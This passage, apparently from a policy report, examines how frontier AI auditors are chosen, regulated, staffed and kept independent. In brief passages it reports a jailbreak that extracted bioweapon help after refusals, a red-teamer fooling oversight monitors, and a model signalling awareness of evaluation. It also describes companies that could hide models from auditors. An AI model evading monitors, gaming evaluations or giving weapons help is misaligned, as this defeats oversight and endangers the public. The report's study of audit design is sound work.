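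AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Its checklist also includes a question on whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. METR could correctly answer "No" for the evaluator who was talking to Anthropic. Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, didn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist either. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

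The general duty to disclose might cover some of these cases, so Bak-Coleman's examples don't prove that AEF-1 allows them to go undisclosed. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and adding questions about the past four years and about discussions of possible jobs would take almost no effort.

Family ties are harder to define. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and then assesses the company she still works for, and argues that no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. The CMA normally treats a close family member's financial interest as the official's own.

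### A researcher with unsold shares

Suppose a safety researcher leaves an AI company in January with $2 million of shares she can't yet sell. In March she joins an auditor that is due to assess her old company in June. She designed some of the safeguards the audit will cover, and her closest friend still works on them.

| Policy | While she owns the shares | If she sells them before June |
|---|---|---|
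| Apollo Research | She can't work on this evaluation | The rule on financial interests no longer excludes her |
| METR | METR must reduce the conflict if possible and disclose the rest | The same duty applies to her other ties |
| Brundage and colleagues | She can't lead; she may join the team if she discloses the shares | A cooling-off period should still apply, or a narrow technical role |
| AEF-1 | The auditor must disclose the conflict | The checklist's employment question doesn't cover her old job |

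Selling the shares matters a lot under some of these rules, but she would still be reviewing her own safeguards and her friend's work. Under a policy that covers only money, she would count as independent five months after she left.

The auditor would do best to keep her off the team that reaches the conclusion, whether or not she sells her shares. It could interview her before the audit starts, as it would any other knowledgeable witness. She could explain which records exist and which tests she didn't trust, as far as her duty of confidentiality to the company allows. The auditor should keep a note of the interview and mention it in its report. She could still assess other companies, but the auditor should disclose her shares in those audits too, since she would profit if a competitor did badly.

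### How strict should the rules be?

The case for leniency is that auditors who know too little also do bad audits. An auditor with no ties to the industry may not know which questions to ask, and could be easier for a company to mislead than a former employee would be. The field is also tiny, and many of the best candidates would stay at the companies if joining an auditor meant giving up valuable shares and a year of other work.

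One practical reason for strict rules is that the public can't tell whether a particular evaluator has resisted temptation, and the experiments suggest that the evaluator can't reliably tell either. Another is that companies that dislike a report, or critics who think it too lenient, will look for personal ties first.

The formula from the section on credibility can show how these considerations trade off. As before, suppose 20% of companies have a serious flaw. The other figures are invented.

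| Team | Flaws it finds | Found flaws it reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with ties | 90% | 75% | 8% |
| Less expert team without ties | 70% | 95% | 8% |
| Experts with ties, as a sceptic sees them | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Experts do the tests, people without ties decide | 90% | 95% | 3% |

The first two teams are equally reliable, but a sceptic who suspects the experts of hiding half of what they find will trust the less expert team more. Dividing the work does better than either team if the experts' ties don't make them search less thoroughly. That is a large assumption, which is the reason to have a second expert, with different ties or none, repeat some of the tests.

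An auditor with 20 evaluators can probably find two or three leaders who own no AI company shares, haven't recently worked for the company being audited and aren't looking for a job there, but it would struggle to find 20 such people. This favours strict rules for the few people who decide what an audit concludes and looser ones for the specialists who help them.

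## Who decides who may audit AI companies?

At present, AI companies mostly decide who may audit them. An accounting firm has to register with a regulator before it can audit a company listed on an American stock exchange, and the regulator can ban it for bad work. Nobody in the United States yet needs official permission to audit a frontier AI company. An evaluator could break every rule in the previous section about shares and job offers and still find work if a company wanted to hire it.

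### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is two pages long, reports Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release.
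2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories accepted that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). For now, there is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it morally binding, but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

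The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the White House's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. But the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there is anything definite to check the company against. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract, and the public might never see a report.

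The accord also doesn't define a qualified or independent auditor. "Auditor or evaluator" could cover a specialist that only tests a model's hacking skills, or an accounting firm that only reads the company's policies. OpenAI might argue that its November agreements with METR and other assessors already meet the commitment. By early December, none of the six companies appeared to have named an auditor for the accord.

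Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, calls this a critical gap. She writes that two developers could both honour the accord with assessments that differ enormously in rigour, and that one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of their work.

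In January 2025 Schellman, which sells accredited assurance, was announced as the certifier of the AI risk management system at Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories. If the accord required accreditation, Schellman would have an advantage over most specialist evaluators. Still, Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate" and concedes that experience in assurance doesn't qualify anyone to assess every part of an AI system.

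Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm with an interest in the answer, argues in an article for Federal News Network that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars leave the market.

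Buyers of AI audits do seem to have this difficulty. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell which auditors are legitimate, and that accreditation is the first thing he would build. The accord adds a problem that Akerlof's car buyers didn't face. Some AI companies may prefer a bad audit, because a company that only wants to say it has an auditor gains nothing from a thorough one.

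### What the European Union requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives somewhat more guidance. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most of the large American developers signed at least its chapter on safety and security, though Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer must have independent external evaluators test its most advanced models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer applies these criteria itself, because the EU keeps no list of approved evaluators. The developer must then justify its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises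 these models.

The Code doesn't require outside evaluators if a developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. It gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of such a search. A developer could realistically find no one in a field with a few hundred specialists, but it could also abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

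The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's choice of auditor. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers. No American authority has a comparable power over the accord's auditors.

### What American states require

| Scheme | What it does | Who approves the auditor | Status in early December 2026 |
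|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers | No public body; the law sets conditions | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Lets auditors apply for official recognition | A state agency | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Bans unregistered people from doing certain AI audits | The same agency keeps the register | Signed in September 2026; applies from 2029 |
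| Connecticut pilot | Tries out voluntary checks by private verifiers | The state | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
| Virginia, SB 384 | Orders a study of such verifiers | Nobody yet | Enacted in spring 2026 |

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. California and New York already had very similar laws on frontier AI, but those laws don't require an auditor to check the safety information that developers must publish. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Illinois auditor must report whether the company followed its own published safety framework, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements. The law requires the auditor to be independent and experienced, and gives the auditor access to the materials it needs.

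However, the company chooses the auditor and redacts the report before sending it to the state, which has no explicit right to see the full version. An official who suspected that a redaction hid a bad finding might have trouble checking.

A first violation can cost up to $1 million and repeat violations up to $3 million. The first fine alone could exceed the price of a basic AAL-1 audit, so a company has little reason to skip the audit, but it has no financial reason to buy a deeper one.

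California's two laws concern the auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. The agency must consider their expertise, staff and independence. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but no part of the fee may depend on the result. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending them on grounds that include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

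No company has to hire one of these organisations. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for the audits themselves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law focuses mainly on who does the audit, so a recognised auditor will have a lot of freedom in how to do it.

Under the second law, AB 1405, auditors must register before they sell or carry out a "covered" audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of the safety framework that California already requires would probably count, but a test of a model's hacking skills might not. Registered auditors must sign their reports, and members of the public can report them for misconduct. The state can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the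 Attorney General.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the legislature's summaries of successive versions of the bill. One earlier version would have banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit and a general rule against interests that would impair independence. An auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job with the company within days of finishing the audit.

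A licence would show customers that the state considers an auditor fit for the work, whereas registration only identifies the auditor. Several legislatures have considered licences. One text before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have required verifiers to get a licence from the state's technology agency, but the law that passed only orders a study. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would also create a licence. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress have circulated a draft that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers.

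### A body that inspects auditors

The best-known overseer of auditors is the PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards and inspects past audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and the others at least every three years. It can fine or ban both firms and individual partners.

Reasonable evidence suggests that inspections make auditors more careful. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, although their local firms audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak internal controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

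An equivalent for AI could start small. If six companies each have one audit a year, an inspector could examine all six files and repeat some of the tests. The difficulty would be finding inspectors who understand the work and don't have ties to the auditors or the AI companies.

The PCAOB had trouble with such ties too. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. People still at the PCAOB leaked more over the next two years, and KPMG staff used the information to improve their audit files before inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in its internal training exams.

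Politicians can also capture an inspector. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members and approves its budget. In December 2017 the SEC, under its chairman Jay Clayton, replaced all five at once. Stan reports that Clayton now chairs the White House task force that agreed the December deadlines with the AI companies. Replacing a board may be justified, particularly after a leak, but it shows how much an inspector depends on the people who appoint it. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

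A federal overseer of AI auditors might be even more exposed to pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A president who wanted good news about American AI companies could pressure an overseer that kept finding fault with their audits.

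### Accreditation

Accreditation involves a chain of private checks. A company hires a certification body such as Schellman to check whether it meets a published standard. An accreditation body reviews the certification body's files and watches some of its audits, and accreditation bodies from different countries review one another. Each European government appoints one national accreditation body, while several private ones operate in the United States.

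The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage the risks of AI, for example by giving named people responsibility for them and keeping records. ISO/IEC 42006 followed in July 2025 and applies to the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what their auditors must know about AI, how they stay impartial, and how much time an audit needs.

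An accredited certificate is good evidence that a company has a system for managing risk, but much weaker evidence about what its models can do, because an auditor can meet ISO/IEC 42006 without being able to uncover a model's hidden abilities. Testing laboratories have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which is closer to METR's work. But it requires laboratories to use methods they can show to be valid, and evaluators still disagree about how to measure many of the most serious risks.

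An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw a certification body's accreditation, or narrow the kinds of work it covers. These sanctions only matter if customers or the law require accreditation. Neither the accord nor the EU's Code requires it, so an AI evaluator that lost its accreditation could carry on testing.

In Fathom's article, Sullivan says audit firms will never seem fully impartial when their clients pay them, and that accreditors ensure everyone follows the right rules. But certification bodies pay the accreditors, so accreditors have the same problem. Government appointment and reviews by foreign accreditors reduce the pressure to please the certification bodies. That pressure would be greater where several accreditors compete for the same customers.

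### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this third approach, wants governments to set safety goals and leave the testing to licensed private experts. The Connecticut pilot follows this pattern, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The main attraction is speed. If a legislature told verifiers to check that a model can't give significant help with a biological weapon, the verifiers could change their tests whenever the models changed.

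The licensing agency chooses the verifiers and can revoke their licences. In most versions of the idea, though, an AI company can choose among the licensed verifiers, and will be tempted to pick the most lenient. Verifiers may then compete for its business by being more lenient. The agency might also hesitate to suspend a verifier that several big companies use, because they would all need a new one at the same time.

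The SEC began officially recognising some credit rating agencies in 1975, and many financial rules then depended on their ratings. Banks and funds needed the ratings whether or not they trusted them, so an agency could go on selling bad ones. A licence for AI verifiers could have the same effect if it came with legal privileges. Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a recognised verifier had approved their models. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case.

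The Federation of American Scientists proposes to take the choice of auditor away from companies. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. This resembles the system that worked in Gujarat, where plants couldn't choose a lenient auditor. The main weakness is that joining would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

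### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

An instructive failure of approved private inspectors comes from medicine. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. To sell them in Europe, it needed a certificate from a *notified body*, a private inspector that a government has designated as competent. Manufacturers could choose any notified body in the EU, and they paid for its work. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large, long-established and well-regarded German testing company.

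TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design documents and its quality-control system. The documents described implants filled with an approved medical silicone, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came.

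TÜV Rheinland kept renewing its approval. The fraud came to light because French surgeons noticed the implants rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French health regulator went to the factory, found containers of the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then, several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

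Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it wasn't using the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland had never examined such records or had the implants tested. But in 2017 the European Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, or to visit without warning. They had to act only if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. The German courts then rejected her claim. French judges disagreed with one another for years, until an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

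As TÜV Rheinland says, PIP deceived it too. It was qualified for the job it had been given, and under the European court's interpretation of the rules, it may have done most of what they required. But nobody was responsible for comparing the paperwork with the product. Official approval established that TÜV Rheinland could review a quality system competently, which was little use against a manufacturer that kept one set of materials to show visitors and used another in the products it sold. An authority that checks only whether an inspector follows the rules won't notice that the rules are inadequate.

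An AI company could cheat in a similar way. It could submit a well-behaved model to the auditor and release a different version, or leave a secret training run out of its records, and its safety framework and committee minutes might still be in perfect order. An auditor would be more likely to catch this if it made unannounced checks that the model in use was the one it had tested. It could also compare the computing power the company used with the training runs it disclosed, much as Schmitt wanted TÜV Rheinland to compare silicone purchases with implants.

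European law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. Teams from several countries jointly inspect the notified bodies. The unannounced visits are the most valuable part for AI, but an AI company may replace its main model several times a year, so its auditor would have to visit far more often. The AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some high-risk uses of AI, though not for the general-purpose models that the Code of Practice covers.

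Lawsuits are also slow to discipline an inspector. In this case, the Paris judgment came 11 years after the scandal broke. When an approved AI system causes harm, it isn't even clear whom the victim should sue. Fathom reports that evaluators face open-ended liability, which discourages people from entering the field. Brown would like specialised insurance for them. This would help good evaluators survive an honest mistake, but evaluators who ignore a warning sign should still have to pay.

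### Who should write the standards?

An inspector can only punish bad audits if there is some agreement about what a good one involves. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini looked for such agreement among people who audited algorithms. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or close to the field, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They concluded that audits were poorly defined, and that outsiders would struggle to verify whether a system had been audited.

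They recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, that auditors disclose their main findings, and that someone formally evaluate the auditors, perhaps through accreditation. Most of their subjects studied harms such as discrimination, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to who audits frontier AI now. But the problem it describes persists. In Fathom's article, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says she has to help every client define what a good result would be, and Brown says there are still no hard standards for what counts as enough testing.

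David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025) that simply writing more standards could make things worse. Companies could ignore the standards or choose among inconsistent ones, and advances in the technology would soon make them out of date. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, as bodies in accounting and aviation do. The board would cover the whole process of developing AI, because a check on the finished product would miss dangers that arise earlier.

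Such a board could work with the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage of AVERI and colleagues proposed, because the levels don't prescribe particular tests. When today's hacking tests are obsolete, it will still matter whether an auditor relied on the company's word. The board could keep the levels fairly stable and update the tests used with them.

Critics of fixed standards are right that they take too long to produce. ISO/IEC 42006, which governs those who audit against ISO/IEC 42001, appeared 19 months after that standard. A model that was at the frontier when the first standard came out was no longer there when the second did. A board would need to issue some guidance within weeks, with an expiry date so that bad guidance doesn't stay in force.

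Rules can also favour large firms, which can afford to comply with them and to send people to the meetings where they are written. In August 2025, *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) put the cost of running the state's scheme, as then drafted, at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split this equally through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small evaluator might lose a third of what it earns from a basic audit. The final law also exempts licensed accountants from some requirements if they meet certain conditions, since they already answer to their own board.

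Finance offers some evidence on how such costs affect small auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Congress created the PCAOB. The firms that left had, on average, done worse work than those that stayed, so their exit probably improved auditing overall. AI has far fewer evaluators to lose, and a small one may be the only group that knows how to test for a particular danger.

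A regulator could reduce this problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and approving auditors for specific tasks. SecureBio could then qualify to test for biological risks without showing that it can audit a company's accounts or governance. A new auditor could get temporary approval while an inspector examined its first few reports. The lead auditor would need broader approval because it is responsible for the whole conclusion.

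The PIP case suggests that overseers should put more effort into checking audits than into approving auditors. An overseer with a small budget would do better to repeat a few randomly chosen tests than to review every applicant's policies in depth. When the six companies in the accord hire their auditors in December, they could make such checks easier by publishing each auditor's name, task and completion date, and by writing into the contract that a second evaluator may inspect the files.

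## How are AI auditing bodies staffed and run?

Besides testing models, an auditor has to negotiate with the company, protect its secrets, interview its staff, weigh unclear evidence and publish a report that both the company and its critics may attack. A specialist organisation such as METR does all this with a few dozen people.

### One audit from contract to report

In November 2026 Transluce agreed to work inside OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December. It will review the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms.

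Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so Transluce's leaders have to stay involved after signing. Negotiating such terms takes a lawyer and a senior researcher who knows what the team will need to see.

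OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could misuse them to keep out a researcher known for harsh findings. An auditor can discourage this by reporting how many of its people the company turned down.

Once the contract is in place, research engineers set up the access. Transluce will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will see their raw reasoning. It will also get selected internal tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's documents arguing that its models are safe. Engineers have to connect unfamiliar models to the auditor's software and work out whether a strange result comes from the model or from a bug. In a 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for people who can work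 fast, debug unfamiliar systems and notice small errors in transcripts.

Auditors often have very little time to test a model. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. A software fault that took a day to fix would have taken up a third of its testing time. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises auditors to develop their tests on open models, which anyone can download, and then transfer them to closed ones.

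An auditor's access can also shrink after it is announced. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert human control. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion.

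The tests need security specialists and experts in each danger. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AI specialists at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. It refused their direct requests but complied after they sent it thousands of prompts using a custom algorithm. A biologist would still have to judge whether the answer would work. METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to act as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

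Auditors also have to replace tests that have become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored close to the maximum on Apollo Research's tests of sabotage ability, which left Apollo less sure of the model's limits. METR has a similar problem with its best-known measure, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and is building a successor.

Interviews and document checks require skills that a model tester may never have needed, such as noticing that a committee's minutes don't match what its members remember. Professional auditors have more practice at this. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees and attestation (formally confirming that something is true). An auditor's lawyer should find out who signs such a statement and what happens if it is false.

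Senior researchers then have to decide how much to trust the evidence. Argon misbehaved less than earlier models in Apollo Research's tests, but it also wrote much more often that it might be in a test. When asked whether it was being tested, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo Research therefore put less trust in the improvement. Logs can also mislead. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Someone who didn't run the tests should challenge the conclusions before the company sees them.

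Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. OpenAI's principles for assessors go further and include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but there is less reason to delay a finding about poor management. A project manager should log every change the company requests and why the auditor accepted or refused it, because otherwise a softened finding could be mistaken for a factual correction.

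Writing up an audit is a substantial task. METR's job advert mentions graphs and separate write-ups for system cards, regulators and social media. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full version, including any bad behaviour in those models that Transluce can't report publicly.

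### Headcounts and budgets

| Body | Staff | Money | Pay or cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | At least 32, plus leaders and policy staff (November 2026) | Spent $8.2 million in 2024; raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 | $250,000–$503,000 in recent adverts for technical posts |
| Apollo Research | 15–20 (January 2026 estimate) | Fees, investment and some donations | $204,000–$385,000 in San Francisco and £136,000–£258,000 in London, for one research post |
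| AVERI | 14 planned | $13 million sought for two years | About $464,000 a year, all costs included |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | £66 million a year | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders |

The Star puts UK AISI's total staff at roughly 100, whereas UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The pay range for Apollo Research is for a researcher in AI security and control and comes from Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

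AVERI sought $13 million, according to Kahn, which would pay for 28 person-years at about $464,000 each. That amount has to cover costs such as offices, travel and legal advice as well as salaries. The $7.5 million that AVERI had raised by its launch would fund the full team for about 14 months.

METR spent about half of its budget on salaries, according to its 2024 tax filing, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. If AVERI's costs split the same way, its average salary would be around $230,000.

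AVERI's budget can also help to estimate what an audit costs. A pilot like Apollo Research's, with six people working for four months, takes two person-years and would cost about $930,000 at AVERI's rate. This is well above the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. The pilot would also occupy about a third of Apollo Research's staff if the organisation is still the size it was in January. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that placing evaluators inside companies may not achieve much if the evaluators get too few resources.

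An auditor has to spend part of its budget on operations staff, because researchers would otherwise have to do much of the hiring, accounts and scheduling themselves. METR's website lists about two people in operations for every seven technical staff.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

METR argues it has to hire people who might otherwise work at the AI companies. The companies' arguments that their models are safe are becoming more complex and depend on details of how they trained the models and built the safeguards. METR thinks only people who keep up with frontier safety research can assess these arguments properly. Its main constraint is finding enough excellent researchers and engineers, and fundraising limits how many it can afford.

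METR's pay has risen quickly. In the 2024 filing, no listed employee earned as much as $286,000, even including pay from a related organisation. That figure is now the bottom of the range for the evaluation post. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Another advert, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered a $21,000 referral bonus. METR would consider paying exceptional researchers much more than the advertised maximum of $450,000.

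Ten more researchers at $350,000 each, the middle of the $250,000 to $450,000 range, would cost $3.5 million a year in salaries. If salaries are still half of METR's costs, the total cost of hiring them would be about $7 million a year, nearly as much as METR spent in 2024.

The UK AI Security Institute can't pay on this scale. It pays at most £145,000, only slightly above the bottom of Apollo Research's London range. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to do what some call a "tour of duty" in government. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, looked likely to reach $900 billion.

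Public service attracts some excellent people, but an institute that relies on people serving short stints has to expect them to leave. It should have at least two people who understand each important test, and keep records good enough for a newcomer to repeat it.

METR's argument for high pay applies most to staff who judge a company's technical claims, and less to those who check committee records, edit reports or manage projects. Apollo Research advertised for a head of legal at $185,000 to $250,000, less than many of its researchers could earn. A new auditor with limited money could pay a few senior researchers close to what AI companies pay, and fill the other posts from professions where those companies have raised pay less.

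### What automation could change

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can, so that others can repeat them and monitoring can continue between audits. METR needs automation too, since it concedes in its advert that its evaluations don't yet consistently have the scale, reliability and speed to play a formal role in regulation. It has released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of evaluations, for others to use.

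METR found in early 2026 that AI agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did markedly worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement. Models have improved since, but the difference suggests that auditors will be able to automate running tests and sorting transcripts before they can automate judging evidence.

Automating tests could save an auditor only part of the labour of an audit. If testing is 60% of the work and automation makes it ten times faster, the audit would still need 46% as much work as before, nearly all of it negotiation, interviews, judgement and writing. An auditor might then need fewer engineers and more people who can question an executive.

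An auditor that uses AI to read transcripts also has to choose whose AI to use. A model from the audited company may share the blind spots of the model under test. A rival's model may not, but using it could send the audited company's secrets to the rival's servers. An open model run on the auditor's own computers avoids both problems, though it may be less capable. Whichever it chooses, the auditor should have people read a random sample of the transcripts the AI marked as harmless.

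### Which form of organisation suits the work?

| Form | Pay | Speed | Legal powers | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | Near company salaries, if donors agree | Fast | None of its own | Depends on donors |
| Specialist company | Similar, and it can offer shares | Fast | None of its own | Depends on clients and investors |
| Government institute | Lower | Fast when companies cooperate | Whatever the law grants | Depends on ministers |
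| Professional firm | Fees from many clients pay for it | Slower at first, because it has to learn about frontier AI | It can sign audits that the law requires | Strong, because most of its income comes from other work |
| Consortium under a lead auditor | Varies between members | Slow to assemble | Those of its members | Weaker, because a specialist may leave |

A government institute can be well funded and have no regulatory power over companies. UK AISI has £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart was due to get about $10 million in 2026, but The Star notes that the British institute has no regulatory power. It was still the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model.

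Stein and colleagues examined who does the auditing in nine high-risk settings, including civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. They divided each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies were more involved when the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. In aviation, for example, public bodies take a large part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

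They concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require examining the model's internals. Private auditors could handle governance, security and black-box tests under public oversight. They estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

The study describes how other industries divide the work, but doesn't measure which arrangement catches more problems, and it describes its own staffing estimate as rough. Still, the reasoning seems sound, because a government can protect national secrets and doesn't need the company's business.

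In practice, private evaluators sometimes see more than public ones. The Star reports that UK AISI's researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained. Four companies gave METR some of this information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, including facts about the models' architecture. To follow Stein and colleagues' advice, a government would probably have to give its institute a legal right to such information, as well as money.

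An auditing body's legal form also affects the pressures it faces. Apollo Research (2026) left its non-profit sponsor in January 2026 because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. It became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Outside investors paid for a new team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. One of the board's three directors is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. A second such director will join if the board grows to six, but the other directors could still outvote them.

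Apollo Research's new monitoring tools could create a conflict of interest, because it wants to sell them first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents, which may include companies it tests. If it sold the tools to OpenAI and then assessed whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving agent, it would be reviewing its own work. Keeping the product team separate from the testing team helps, but both still belong to the same company. Apollo Research could at least say in each report whether the audited company is also a customer.

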